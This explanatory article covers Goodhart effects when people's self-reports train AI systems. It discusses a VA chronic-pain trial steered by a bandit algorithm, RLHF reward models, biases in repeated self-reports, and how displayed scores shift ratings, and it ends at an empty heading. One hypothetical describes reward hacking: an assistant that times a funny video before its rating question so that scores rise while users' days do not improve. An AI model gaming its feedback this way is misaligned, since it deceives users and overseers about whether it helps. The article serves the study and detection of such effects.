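# Gaming and Goodhart effects when people's self-reports are used to steer AI systems

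## What it means to steer an AI system by people's own reports

A self-report measure is a number that comes from asking people about their own state, experience or satisfaction, such as a pain rating from 0 to 10 or a thumbs-up under a chatbot's reply. Doctors, pollsters and employers have collected such numbers for decades, mostly for people to read. Some AI systems also record which of their actions came before better answers, and take those actions more often. The answers then serve as a training signal, also called a reward, which is the number a learning system is adjusted to increase.

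Designers have good reason to steer AI systems by people's own reports, because no instrument measures pain, low mood or loneliness from the outside, and asking is easy. But the answer is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what the designers care about, and a system that learns from the answer learns about the pain or the mood only through it.

### The loop

Suppose a company sells a phone assistant that manages reminders, suggests plans and makes conversation. Every evening it asks users to rate their day from 1 to 10, and the company tunes it to raise those ratings.

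The loop starts with the user's state. She has had a tense meeting, a good lunch and a headache. To turn these into an answer, say a 6, she has to remember the day, decide how much the headache counts, and apply her own sense of what a 6 means. The software then combines her answer with others, perhaps averaging over her week or over all users, and it needs a rule for evenings when someone doesn't answer. If people tend to skip the question after bad days, an average over the remaining evenings will be too high.

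The software then compares the scores that followed different behaviours (a reminder at seven or none, a chatty tone or a plain one) and adjusts the assistant toward those that preceded higher scores. Optimisation pressure is how hard the software searches for high-scoring behaviour. The pressure is light if it only chooses between two reminder times, and heavy if it reworks every sentence the assistant produces, over millions of evenings. When the user next answers, she is reporting on a day that the assistant has helped to shape, and by now she may have some idea of how her answers affect its behaviour.

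A thermostat runs a loop of the same shape, except that a thermometer gains nothing from a warmer room.

### A trial that ran on daily pain reports

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) ran such a loop on real patients between July 2017 and April 2020. In *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools*, Piette, Newman and colleagues (2022) tested whether software could decide how much therapist time each person with chronic back pain should get. The treatment was cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), a talking therapy for changing the thoughts and habits that make pain more disabling. CBT helps these patients, but there aren't enough therapists to provide it.

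The trial enrolled 278 patients, most of them men, with an average age of 64. All were to have ten weeks of therapy, with a coping skills manual and a daily walking goal. The comparison group was offered ten 45-minute telephone sessions with a therapist. The researchers assigned patients to the AI and comparison groups at a ratio of 1.4 to 1, to give the algorithm more to learn from.

Patients in the AI group took a short automated phone call every day. Psychiatric News, in *Artificial Intelligence May Help More Patients Access Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy for Chronic Pain* (2022), lists what they reported: step counts, sleep, pain intensity, interference (how far pain got in the way of daily activities), mood, self-efficacy, practice of the CBT skills, and progress toward their goals. Once a week the software used these reports to recommend one of three kinds of contact, which Healio's *For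 chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard care* (2022) describes:

- a 45-minute call with a therapist, centred on difficulties with skill practice and activity goals;
- a 15-minute call in which a therapist reinforced the skills and dealt with obstacles to practising them;
- an automated session with a recorded message from the therapist, who had looked at the patient's reports.

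Only part of what patients reported counted as reward. In the trial's protocol, Piette (2016) planned to reward step counts alone, on the ground that they are an objective measure of physical function. The algorithm would use pain-related functioning and skill practice to inform its choice, but not as part of the reward. By the time the trial ran, the reward also included a subjective rating. A later paper from the same group, Piette (2023), *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk While Conserving Counselor Time*, describes the reward as a combination of daily reports of pedometer steps and pain-related interference. Patients reported the steps themselves too, reading the number off the pedometer and keying it into a telephone.

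The protocol named the algorithm as LinUCB, which belongs to a family called contextual bandits: methods that choose repeatedly among a few options and learn from the result of each choice. In its standard form LinUCB picks the option $a$ with the highest value of

$$\hat r_a(x) + \alpha\, u_a(x)$$

where $x$ is what the system knows about the patient that week, $\hat r_a(x)$ is the reward it predicts from option $a$, $u_a(x)$ is its uncertainty about that prediction, and $\alpha$ sets how much weight uncertainty gets. The second term makes the system try options it knows little about. The VA system pooled experience across patients, so that one veteran's reports also affected what similar veterans received.

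The main outcome was the Roland Morris Disability Questionnaire, scored from 0 to 24, with higher scores meaning more disability. According to the trial's abstract, reproduced by Neuroscience News, the AI group scored 0.72 points lower than the comparison group at three months (95% confidence interval −2.06 to 0.62) and 1.24 points lower at six months (−2.48 to 0). The trial was meant to show that the AI version was not meaningfully worse, and the results were comfortably within the 2-point limit set in the protocol. At six months, 37% of the AI group and 19% of the comparison group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, and 29% and 17% had one in pain intensity. The abstract reports no significant differences in the secondary outcomes, so the claim that the AI version was better is weaker than the claim that it was as good.

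The AI group used 30% of the clinician time that ten full sessions would have taken, according to Healio, which works out to about 135 minutes per patient instead of 450. In the AI group, 82% of patients completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in the other group, though a recorded session is presumably easier to complete than a 45-minute call. The University of Michigan's release, *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*, quotes Piette as saying that the same number of clinicians could treat twice as many people.

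### What a patient could gain by answering differently

The saving depends on moving patients away from therapists, and the software decided whom to move based on what they entered. Under the protocol, patients who progressed toward their goals would move to shorter and then automated contact, while those who seemed to need more would return to long calls. A veteran who valued talking to the therapist therefore had a reason to report poor progress. This is an inference from the design, and nobody has shown that patients acted on it.

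Patients could have figured this out, at least if the trial followed its protocol, because the handbook described the different kinds of session and a weekly message told each patient which kind came next. Skipping the daily calls would also have worked, since the software made cautious choices when reports were missing. In the extreme, a patient would get a full therapist session every week. The walking goal gave patients another reason to report low numbers. It was the previous week's average plus 10%, so a patient who reported fewer steps got an easier goal.

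A patient who found the long calls a chore had the opposite incentive, since reporting that they felt well could get them out of the calls. The algorithm also learned from what followed each kind of contact, so the most effective way to get long calls was probably to report gains after long calls and setbacks after recorded messages, rather than simply to report misery. Few patients would plan that, but someone who enjoyed the calls might honestly report the same pattern because they felt better on the days after them.

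Piette's protocol describes two planned tests of whether patients' reports were reliable. One compared the reports with patient characteristics that ought to predict functioning, such as age and other diagnoses. The other examined whether each report correlated with the ones around it. The software would also discard dramatic jumps in step counts as probable errors. These checks help catch mis-keyed numbers and random answers, but a patient who subtracted a thousand steps from every day's count would pass them. The protocol contains no test for strategic answers, though one was feasible at least for step counts. It mentions an earlier trial in which veterans with back pain uploaded their pedometer data, which avoids having patients enter the counts on a telephone keypad.

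The disability questionnaire is the strongest evidence that the loop did not go badly wrong. Research assistants were to collect it by telephone at three and six months, when the ten-week course should have ended, and it played no part in the reward. It was therefore a held-out measure, which designers keep out of training and use only to check whether the trained measure still measures what it did before. It is still a self-report from the same people, but by then a bad score could no longer get them a therapist. The low total of therapist time is further evidence, because it shows that if patients did adjust their answers to get long calls, they did not get many.

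### When the reward is nothing but self-report

The same group's next system had less to hold on to. PowerED, which Piette's 2023 paper evaluates, served 228 emergency-department patients who had pain and had reported some recent misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week for twelve weeks it chose among a brief automated call, a longer automated call and a 20-minute call with a counsellor. Its reward was a risk score built from three questions about the previous 24 hours: whether the patient had taken more opioid medication than prescribed, had taken someone else's, or had used it for other problems such as poor sleep or anxiety. Each answer scored 1 for "several times", 2 for "once or twice" and 3 for "not at all". The software averaged the answers over the week and computed

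$$\text{risk} = 7 - [(q_1 - 1) + (q_2 - 1) + (q_3 - 1)]$$

so that three answers of "not at all" gave 1, the best score, and three of "several times" gave 7. A patient who reported taking no opioid pills that week scored 1 automatically.

As the designers hoped, counsellor calls fell from 33.5% of choices in the first five weeks to 16.4% after 125 weeks. Among the patients at highest initial risk, the estimated weekly score fell from 2.3 to 1.3 over roughly the same period. Either these patients misused opioids less or they admitted it less, and the reward is the same in both cases. Piette acknowledges that some patients probably underreported, that the validity of the reports was unknown, and that the system had no objective information on medication use, overdoses or unplanned hospital visits. Patients also answered only about half of the calls, compared with 88% in the VA trial.

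The designers removed one incentive to lie by giving patients who denied taking opioids other questions instead, so a denial did not shorten the call. But patients might still conceal misuse for other reasons, such as embarrassment or fear of losing a prescription.

Step counts are also an imperfect substitute for asking people. *Using Daily Ratings to Examine Treatment Dose and Response in CBT for Chronic Pain*, a secondary analysis of an earlier trial, found that 66% of participants achieved a clinically significant increase in daily steps during treatment, while 46% achieved a meaningful decrease in pain intensity. A system that learned from steps alone would count some people as successes even though their pain had hardly changed. Rewarding a reported symptom alongside steps, as the VA trial ended up doing, fixes that problem but restores the incentive to game those reports.

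### Rating a reply and reporting on a life

Far more people encounter this kind of loop in chatbots, where it usually takes the form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers show people two replies to the same request and ask which is better. They then train a second model, the reward model, to predict these judgements. It gives every reply a score $r$, and in the usual set-up the predicted probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B is $1/(1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)})$. This is one half when the scores are equal and close to 1 when A's is much higher. The developers then adjust the chatbot so that its replies score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. They use a reward model because people are slow, while the model can score millions of replies that no person will ever read. This makes it a proxy for a proxy, since it predicts people's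 judgements, which themselves stand in for quality. Developers can also use thumbs-up clicks from ordinary users in this process.

Rating a single reply differs from answering the evening question. A second person can read the reply and disagree with the rating, but no one else experienced the user's day. The rating also concerns something the system made, whereas a score for the day depends mostly on sleep, work and family, with the assistant having at most a minor influence. Learning from such a noisy signal takes many answers, and reports about a person's life arrive slowly. Piette makes this point about the VA system, which had a few reports from a few hundred patients, while an online shop can draw on millions of purchases.

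Asking people in the evening how their day went could capture delayed effects that an immediate rating misses. If advice reads well tonight but goes wrong on Thursday, it gets a good rating tonight, but a report on Thursday could in principle reflect the harm. People who report on their own day are also affected by what the system does next, whereas a paid rater comparing two replies is seldom affected by either.

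### Goodhart's law and two ways to fail

Goodhart's law, which describes the general worry about steering by a proxy, comes from monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks tried to restrain inflation by setting targets for the growth of the money supply, relying on past relationships between money and the rest of the economy, but those relationships broke down. In *Goodhart's Law* (2018), a reposted first-person account, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls that some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years. But he was struck that the breakdown looked most extreme for the measures that the authorities had picked as targets. At a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, he said as a humorous aside that it was a law that a regularity found in past data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" by people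 who want to use it for control. Ed Crooks, writing about fuel-economy rules on a University of Chicago site, notes that people now apply the idea to healthcare, financial regulation and energy standards.

A Goodhart effect is the weakening of the link between a proxy and its target once someone or something optimises the proxy. Goodhart described a tendency, and its strength depends partly on how hard the proxy is optimised. The VA algorithm chose among three contacts about ten times per patient, for roughly 160 patients, so it had little room to discover a strange way of raising the score. A language model that can vary every word of every message has much more room to do so.

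When self-reports steer an AI system, either the respondent or the system can weaken the link between the reports and what they are meant to measure. In respondent gaming, people answer untruthfully because of what they expect the answer to bring about. For example, the user of the evening assistant might notice that it clears her reminders for the next day after she answers 4 and suggests new projects after she answers 8. She likes the quiet, so she starts giving 4s. In reward hacking, the system raises its training signal without doing what the signal was meant to measure. The assistant might find that answers are higher when the question comes right after a funny video, and start showing one at five to nine. The answers would then rise, and all of them would be honest, even though the days were no better than before.

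The two problems call for different remedies. Asking the question at a fixed moment and in fixed wording would block the trick with the video, but the user could still give false 4s. Keeping her from learning what a 4 leads to would prevent those, but not the trick. In this example the two problems also push the score in opposite directions, so a company that watched only the average could see no change and conclude that nothing was wrong.

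## How daily answers change when nothing depends on them

Even if the evening assistant never changes its behaviour and the user always answers honestly, her ratings may drift over the first weeks. The company has to know how large this drift is before it attributes a shift in ratings to gaming or to the software.

The evidence comes from experience sampling, also called ecological momentary assessment, in which researchers ask people short questions about their current state at least once a day. Participants often get a small payment for answering, but it doesn't depend on what they answer. Researchers tend to assume, usually without saying so, that a question means the same on the fortieth evening as on the first. Stone, Schneider and colleagues collected evidence against this assumption in *Intensive, Repeated Self-Report Measures* (2026), though they stress that the changes they describe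 don't occur in every study.

### First answers run high

People who describe their symptoms twice tend to report fewer and milder ones the second time. Researchers have noticed this for more than 50 years and have often called it attenuation, which implies that the later answers are too low, but the first answers could equally be too high. To find out which, Shrout, Stadler and colleagues (*Initial elevation bias in subjective reports*, 2017) randomly assigned people to start answering on different days.

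One of their four experiments followed American law graduates through the weeks around the bar examination. The main group filled in a form every morning and evening for 44 days, ending a week after the exam. Smaller groups first filled it in two weeks before the exam, the day before it, or a week after it. A week after the exam, the main group had calmed down. The graduates who first answered then were typically on holiday, yet their morning anxiety was 0.84 standard deviations higher than the main group's. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average, and psychologists count a gap of 0.8 as large. High anxiety a week after an exam is implausible, so the first answers were more likely too high than the main group's were too low. Only 23 graduates were in this late group, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

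The main group showed the same pattern. Their morning anxiety was 0.47 standard deviations higher on day 1 than on day 8, even though the exam was a week closer on day 8.

A second experiment, with pre-medical students, shows how much this can distort a result. The students' morning anxiety fell by 1.00 standard deviation from the day before their exam to the day after. Shrout and colleagues estimate that the fall would have appeared to be 1.56 standard deviations if the students had first reported on the day before the exam.

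The size of the effect depends on the question. In the bar-exam experiment, the median elevation was 0.54 for negative moods and physical symptoms but 0.07 for positive moods. A company that asks about stress or pain should therefore expect ratings to fall early on in a way that looks like relief, while ratings of how good the day was may hardly change.

Nobody knows why first answers tend to be high. Perhaps starting a study makes people more aware of their feelings and so more anxious. To test this, the researchers had some college students report on their roommates' distress instead of their own. Their first reports were also high, by 0.13 standard deviations, compared with 0.29 when students reported their own distress. Filling in a form about someone else can't change how that person feels, so a real change in mood can explain at most part of the effect. Another possibility is that people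 give more moderate answers as they become familiar with a form.

Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. Anvari, Efendic and colleagues, in *Bias in Self-Reports*, ran three experiments with 5,285 online participants and found it again for negative moods and symptoms. But Cerino, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Little Evidence for Consistent Initial Elevation Bias in Self-Reported Momentary Affect*, analysed seven experience-sampling studies together and found little consistent evidence of it, and *Comparing Likert and visual analogue scales in ecological momentary assessment* reports none. The experiments deserve more weight on whether the effect exists, because they randomised starting days, which separates the effect from real changes in people's lives. A company would have to measure how large it is for a given question and group of users. The simplest precautions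 are to throw away the first few answers or to let people practise before the answers count.

### Quicker answers and more of the same

People also answer faster over time. Stone and colleagues describe a University of Southern California study in which 706 adults received up to 42 prompts in a week. Their response times fell by 32%, with most of the drop in the first nine prompts. This could be harmless, since people get faster at a familiar form, but it matters if they have stopped reading the questions, which researchers call careless responding. In another study in the review, the share of suspiciously fast answers rose from 3% to 8% over 49 prompts in seven days.

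Response rates don't necessarily reveal the problem. In *Understanding the Relationship Between Ecological Momentary Assessment Methods, Sensed Behavior, and Responsiveness*, Cook, Walker and colleagues (2025) pooled nine studies with 454 participants, most of them older adults, who received about 146,000 prompts on smartwatches or tablets. Participants answered 80% of the prompts, and this rate did not fall over time, although fewer people remained in the longest studies. But each person's answers became more alike, with the variance falling by 0.363 on a scale from 1 to 5 between the first and second half of their answers.

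They also counted an answer as careless if it was within 0.2 of the answer that person gave most often. By this definition, 56% of answers were careless, and the share rose between the two halves. The size of the rise is unclear because it is 0.022 in the paper's abstract but 0.22 in its results. The definition is also rough, because a retired person whose days are much the same would honestly give much the same answer each day and be counted as careless.

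Estimates of carelessness depend heavily on what researchers count. Portillo-Van Diest, Mortier and colleagues (2024), in *Ecological Momentary Assessment of Mental Health Problems Among University Students*, sent 782 students in Spain up to 56 mood surveys each over two weeks. They flagged 0.86% of completed surveys because the student took less than a second per question or gave the same answer to every question. They also classed 17.5% of the students as potentially careless because they completed fewer than 25 surveys or gave inconsistent answers, such as ratings of nervousness that were unrelated to how worried or upset they felt. The 17.5% figure probably overstates carelessness, since students who miss surveys may be busy. The 0.86% figure misses careless students who vary their answers and respond at a normal speed.

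Missing answers can do more damage than careless ones, because some groups are less likely to answer than others. Students who had experienced sexual assault or rape in the previous year completed about 20% fewer surveys than other students, and those who screened positive for alcohol problems completed about 11% fewer. Students who had attempted suicide in the previous year were much less likely to join the study. A system that learned from these answers would have less data on the students who might most need help.

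### What hidden sensors found in paper diaries

Besides answering carelessly, people may fail to answer when asked. An experiment with paper diaries showed that people's reports of when they answered can be far from the truth. In *Patient non-compliance with paper diaries*, Stone, Shiffman and colleagues (2002) asked people with chronic pain to record their pain at three set times a day for three weeks. Some used a paper diary in a binder with sensors that recorded when it was open. Others used an electronic diary that time-stamped each entry.

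According to the times patients wrote on the paper forms, 90% of their entries were on schedule, but the sensors showed that the true figure was 11%. The trade magazine PharmaVoice gives 20% for a more lenient test that allowed a 90-minute window around each scheduled time. The full report, *Patient compliance with paper and electronic diaries*, adds that the binders stayed shut on 32% of days. Many patients had evidently filled in several days' entries in one sitting and written in the scheduled times.

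Patients with the electronic diary made 94% of their entries on time, so the schedule was not too demanding. The electronic diary also had features meant to keep patients on schedule, which the paper one lacked, so the time stamp alone can't explain the better compliance. A company that sold electronic diaries supported the study in kind, and one of the company's founders was an author, but the gap between 90% and 11% is too wide to dismiss on those grounds.

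The patients gained nothing by misstating their pain, and nothing in the experiment suggests that they did, but they did misreport when they had recorded it, presumably to look conscientious. For a learning system, the time of a rating matters almost as much as the rating itself. If a user fills in Wednesday's rating on Sunday, from memory and influenced by Sunday's mood, the system will treat it as a response to what the assistant did on Wednesday.

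### What quality checks catch

A phone app records the time of every answer, so it can prevent the backdating that made the paper diaries unreliable. It can close Wednesday's question on Wednesday night and leave a missed answer blank. But a time stamp only shows when the user tapped a number, and she may have tapped it without thinking about her day.

Response-time flags are meant to catch careless answers. They work best with long questionnaires, because nobody can read twelve questions in five seconds, and are much less useful for a single familiar question. In *Examining reactivity to intensive longitudinal ecological momentary assessment* (Cajita, Rathbun and colleagues, 2023), people who had answered the same six to nine questions about a thousand times took a median of 20 seconds to complete the whole survey, or two to three seconds per question. Someone who has rated her evening every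 day for three months can give an honest answer in about a second. A flag that removed every one-second answer would remove many honest ones, and it would miss a user who waited ten seconds while thinking about something else.

Attention checks are questions with a known right answer, such as "please choose 3 here". They show whether the user read that question, but they make the survey longer. In the nine studies that Cook and colleagues pooled, people answered fewer prompts when each prompt contained more questions (correlation −0.43). Researchers can also ask the same thing in opposite directions, such as how well and how unwell someone feels, and discard surveys in which the two answers conflict.

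The Spanish study suggests that if the company drops everyone who often misses the question, it will drop a disproportionate number of people in trouble. Portillo-Van Diest and colleagues recommend running the analysis with and without the suspect respondents. For the assistant, that would mean checking whether it learns to behave differently when those users are excluded.

These checks would not catch a first answer that is too high, a careful user whose idea of a good day has changed, or a user who thinks about the question and then lies.

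### Does being asked change how people feel?

Asking someone every evening how she feels could change her feelings, or at least how well she knows them. Researchers call such changes reactivity. Sometimes the feelings themselves change and sometimes only the reports do, and it's hard to tell which without an outside measure.

In *Measurement reactivity in ambulatory assessment*, Ottenstein, Hasselhorn and Lischetzke (2024) randomly assigned 313 students in Germany to three or nine prompts a day for a week. Three times a day, the students also said how easy it was to rate their mood and how certain they were of the rating, which the researchers used to measure emotional clarity. Clarity rose by 0.28 points over the week on a scale from 1 to 7, while mood showed no trend. The number of prompts made no difference to clarity or mood, although nine prompts a day should have a bigger effect than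 three if being asked changes people.

The rise in clarity may partly reflect practice with the form, since the question asks how easy it was to give a rating, and ratings get easier to give as they become routine. The experiment had no comparison group that went the week without being asked, so it can't separate practice from insight.

Other results are mixed but mostly reassuring. Ottenstein and colleagues list earlier studies that found no change in pain, stress, rumination or negative mood, and a few that found more drinking, more misuse of prescription drugs or more suicidal thinking among teenagers. In one experiment, people low in depression grew happier when researchers asked them often, while people high in depression grew happier when asked less often.

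In the longest test, Cajita and colleagues studied 132 people who completed an average of 1,062 short surveys about eating and mood over a year. The researchers randomly varied how many prompts people got. People's eating habits changed a good deal, but the changes were not significantly related to how many surveys they had completed. However, all of them were in a weight-loss programme that already required them to record their food, exercise and weight every day. A few more questions may have little effect on people who already monitor themselves that closely, which an assistant's users normally don't.

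Researchers worry most that asking will do harm when the questions are about suicidal thoughts. In *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) asked 83 outpatients in China about such thoughts three times a day, typically for two weeks, and the thoughts became slightly less severe as the surveys went on. This is some evidence against harm, but poor evidence that asking helps, because the study had no comparison group and recruited people who had recently had suicidal thoughts, many of whom would have improved anyway. The research team also called or messaged patients within 15 minutes of a high answer, which might have helped them or taught them to answer lower. A few patients found the questions distressing, and one said the questionnaire made them dwell on negative feelings.

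For the evening assistant, reactivity is probably a smaller worry than careless answers. Even if the average effect of being asked is close to zero, some users might feel worse for it, so the company should let people turn the question off.

### When a 7 no longer means what it did

A person can read the question carefully and answer honestly, yet give a different number for the same state because her standard has changed. Stone and colleagues give the example of childbirth, which may lead someone to redefine the top of the pain scale. She then rates a headache 4 that she would once have rated 6, so her ratings improve even though her headaches haven't changed.

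Treatment can have the same effect. A therapy that teaches patients to see their pain as less threatening may lead them to give a lower rating to an unchanged sensation. *FITNET's Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioural Therapy Is Ineffective and May Impede Natural Recovery*, a critical review of one treatment for chronic fatigue, calls this kind of change response-shift bias. But if the therapy aims to make pain trouble patients less, the lower rating may be the intended result rather than a bias.

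The opposite shift can hide a real improvement. If the assistant makes a user's days better, she may come to expect good days and give a 7 only to even better ones.

Happiness researchers have long disagreed about why average reported happiness has hardly risen in some rich countries while incomes have grown a great deal. Some researchers think happiness itself has hardly risen, because people get used to money or compare themselves with neighbours who have also become richer. Others think people have become happier but now demand more of life before they rate it a 7. Average ratings would stay flat in either case, so the ratings alone can't show which explanation is right.

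A related objection is that the numbers may only rank how people feel, without showing how far apart the ranks are. Suppose one version of the assistant leads two users to answer 6 and 6, and another leads them to answer 4 and 9. The averages are 6 and 6.5, so the software selects the second version. But if the difference in feeling between 4 and 6 is much larger than the difference between 6 and 9, the first version may have done more good. Defenders of averaging reply that people seem to space their answers fairly evenly. That makes large errors less likely, though it doesn't help if the spacing changes over time.

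Vignettes offer a way to measure such changes. A vignette is a short, fixed description of someone else's life or day, which people rate on the same scale as their own. Survey researchers use them to correct self-rated health, as *Reporting biases in self-assessed physical and cognitive health status of older Europeans* notes, and the same logic applies to happiness. Suppose that a user turns the quality of her day, $s$, into a rating

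$$r = a + b\,s$$

where $a$ reflects how generous she is and $b$ how far apart she spreads her answers. She also rates two vignettes whose quality, $v_1$ and $v_2$, never changes. If she uses the same $a$ and $b$ for them, her ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$ give

$$\frac{r - r_1}{r_2 - r_1} = \frac{s - v_1}{v_2 - v_1}$$

and her personal way of using the scale has dropped out. Say that in March she gives her own day a 6 and the two vignettes 3 and 8. Her day is then three fifths of the way from the worse vignette to the better one. In June she again gives her day a 6, but now rates the same vignettes 2 and 7, which puts her day four fifths of the way up. The 6 has stayed put while her days have improved.

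This only works if she judges strangers by the standards she applies to herself and reads the descriptions the same way each time. If she is harder on herself than on others, the correction still works as long as that difference stays constant. She may also remember that she gave a description an 8 last time and repeat the rating. Rating two extra descriptions every evening would be a burden, so it would make more sense for a company to ask once a month, using several interchangeable versions.

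### A change of behaviour in week two

Suppose the company adds a question asking users to rate their stress from 0 to 10, and answers have a standard deviation of 2 points. The assistant asks a user this question when she signs up and again on day 8, the day after it starts clearing her less important reminders. If first answers are too high by 0.47 standard deviations, as they were for morning anxiety among the law graduates, her stress will appear to fall by 0.9 points even if clearing the reminders had no effect. Software that compares answers before and after the change will rate it as effective and start clearing everyone's less important reminders.

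If only the first answer is inflated, averaging the first seven daily answers reduces the overestimate to about 0.13 points. But averaging does not correct slower drifts, such as a gradual change in what a user means by a 5.

A randomised comparison group deals with both. The company picks half the users at random to get the new behaviour in week two, while the rest keep the old one. If drift changes answers by an average of $d$ and the new behaviour changes them by an average of $e$, the average change is $d + e$ in the first group and $d$ in the second. Subtracting the second from the first leaves $e$. The company doesn't need to know why the answers drift or by how much, only that they drift equally in both groups. Shrout and colleagues make the same point about randomised trials, and add that the early fall in a comparison group can easily be mistaken for a placebo effect.

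Randomisation can't restore information lost to careless answers. If a third of users give their habitual 5 whatever happens, an effect of 0.6 points among the others will show up as 0.4, and the software may overlook a change that helps. Randomisation also fails if the new behaviour alters the drift. An assistant that praises users for small successes might teach them to call an ordinary day a good one, and the comparison would count that as an improvement. If the new behaviour annoys unhappy users so much that they stop answering, the average in the group given that behaviour will rise because their low scores are missing, so the company should compare how many people answer in each group as well as what they say. *First-interview response patterns of intensive longitudinal psychological and health data* also warns that first-day biases in both the level and the spread of answers could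 affect comparisons with a control group.

If the system keeps learning, its behaviour keeps changing, so one experiment at launch is not enough. The company needs to keep choosing some behaviours at random, or keep a random group of users on the old version. In the VA pain trial, the comparison group protected the conclusion about the programme as a whole, but not what the algorithm learned from week to week about the three kinds of contact. Patients were to move to recorded messages as they made progress. If reports of pain interference drifted down over the ten weeks for any of the reasons above, those messages would have got some of the credit, unless the software adjusted for how long each patient had been answering.

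## How an expected or displayed score shifts the answer

Many apps show people a number before asking them for one. A shop displays a product's average rating next to the box for a new rating, and the evening assistant might open its question with "We expect today was a 7". A user whose day was really a 5 may then answer a little higher than she would have without the forecast, even if she has no wish to mislead anyone.

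At least four things could raise her answer. She might start from the 7 and adjust down too little, which psychologists call anchoring. The 7 might cheer her up and improve her evening. She might remember giving 7s all week and want to be consistent. Or she might take the 7 as a hint about what the company hopes to hear. Her higher answer is accurate if the number cheered her up, but otherwise it partly measures the company's own forecast.

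### Films, television and jokes

The first experiments used MovieLens, a website where members rate films and see predictions of how much they will like others. In *Is seeing believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked members to re-rate films. Members who saw no prediction were highly consistent. Those who saw a prediction that the researchers had set one point above or below their old rating tended to move toward it. According to a press release on the study, reposted by Innovations Report as *Good ratings gone bad*, some members switched from a negative rating to a positive one or the reverse. Members' first-time ratings also shifted toward the prediction, whether or not the researchers had skewed it.

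Members noticed a problem, since they were less satisfied with the system when its predictions were inaccurate. But the skewed predictions still shifted their ratings, so a company can't count on users to resist a bad prediction just because they dislike it.

These members were recalling films, some of which they may have seen years earlier, so the prediction could have filled a gap in their memory. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do recommender systems manipulate consumer preferences?*, avoided this problem by asking people to rate a programme they had just watched. In the first of three experiments, about 200 people watched the same episode of a little-known sitcom. Some saw an invented prediction of 1.5 stars out of 5, and others saw one of 4.5 stars. People who saw the high number before the episode rated it 3.48 on average, those who saw the low number rated it 2.78,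 and a control group that saw no number rated it 3.22.

Other participants saw the number only after the episode had finished, and the gap was nearly as large, at 0.55 points instead of 0.70. The number couldn't have affected how funny they found the episode while they were watching. This suggests that it mostly affects the rating rather than the enjoyment, although it could still affect how people remember the previous twenty minutes.

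The researchers also told some participants that the recommender was at an early stage of development and that its prediction was tentative. The gap then fell from 0.70 to 0.25 points, and a gap that small could be chance. Adomavicius and colleagues conclude that a prediction's effect on people's answers depends on how reliable they think the system is. But with about 30 people in each condition, the drop could be chance too. If the researchers are right, an assistant's forecasts will distort answers more as users come to trust it.

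The second experiment used predictions from a working recommender, which the researchers raised or lowered by 1.5 points. Ratings averaged 0.40 points above the recommender's real prediction in the raised group and 0.12 below it in the lowered group. In the third, 61 people rated jokes alongside predictions that the researchers had shifted by up to 1.5 points either way. Ratings moved by an average of 0.35 points for every point of shift, compared with 0.23 and 0.17 in the two television experiments. The effect varied widely between people, with individual correlations between the shift in the prediction and the shift in the rating ranging from −0.27 to 0.87.

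If someone's rating of a joke depends on a predicted score that researchers picked at random, the rating is partly information about that score, and a system that treats it as information about the joke will learn the wrong thing. This is true even if people have no stored rating for the prediction to distort, and instead make up their minds when asked, using the prediction to help them decide. That may be how people rate jokes, but it is less plausible for a headache.

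### False sleep scores

A score could also change how people feel or function. Draganich and Erdal tested this in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning* (2014) by giving participants invented figures for how much of the night they had spent in REM sleep, the phase with the most vivid dreams. They told some participants 28.7% and said this was above average, and told others 16.2% and said this was below average.

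The main outcomes were tests of performance. Participants who believed they had slept well did better at adding numbers read aloud and at producing words on request. The false figure made no difference to how well they remembered strings of digits or matched symbols to digits. Draganich and Erdal included control conditions to check whether participants were just playing along, and concluded that they were not.

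In *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports in people with insomnia*, Gavriloff and colleagues (2018) gave participants wrist trackers and false feedback about their night's sleep. People told they had slept badly reported lower mood and alertness and more fatigue during the day than people told they had slept well. They may really have felt worse. They may also have based their answers on the feedback, or described the sort of day the researchers seemed to expect.

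A later study found no effect, though it measured different things. In *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022) gave 54 healthy sleepers a good or poor sleep score and said that it reflected their usual sleep. The poor score did not increase racing thoughts at bedtime or change how continuously people said they slept. The insomnia result could still hold, because people who already worry about sleep may react more strongly to a bad score. The study was also a small pilot, and with about 27 people in each group, it would miss a difference of half a standard deviation more often than not.

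Experiments outside sleep research suggest that expectations change how people judge their performance more reliably than they change the performance itself. Schwarz and Büchel (2015), in *Cognition and the Placebo Effect*, led people to expect that tones of certain frequencies would help or hinder them on a task. The expectation strongly affected how well people thought they had done but not their actual performance. *The Role of Self-Transcendence and Cognitive Processes in the Response Expectancy Effect* reports that encouraging instructions did not improve memory, though some participants judged their own performance more accurately after receiving them.

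There are exceptions. In *Evidence for Cognitive Placebo and Nocebo Effects in Healthy Individuals*, Turi, Bjørkedal and colleagues (2018) gave 80 people fake brain stimulation and found that suggestion changed both how well people thought they had done and how they learned from wins and losses. *Placebo- and Nocebo-Effects in Cognitive Neuroenhancement* describes an experiment in which people who expected an hour of memory training to make them more intelligent scored higher on a reasoning test afterwards. These results make Draganich and Erdal's finding believable, but an effect on two tests out of four is not enough to assume that a bad sleep score makes people think less clearly.

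Genuine feedback may help when someone explains it. *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables*, a trial with 113 people who had insomnia symptoms, compared five weeks of sleep-tracker data and guidance on interpreting it with ordinary advice about sleep. The feedback group reported less severe insomnia afterwards. Doctors diagnose insomnia from what patients say about their sleep, so a change in how patients perceive their sleep can be a real improvement. The trial's protocol, *Does changing perceptions of sleep by incorporating sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, also notes that trackers that compare users with the general population may lead some of them to anxiously pursue perfect sleep, which clinicians call orthosomnia.

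### Earlier answers and the wish to please

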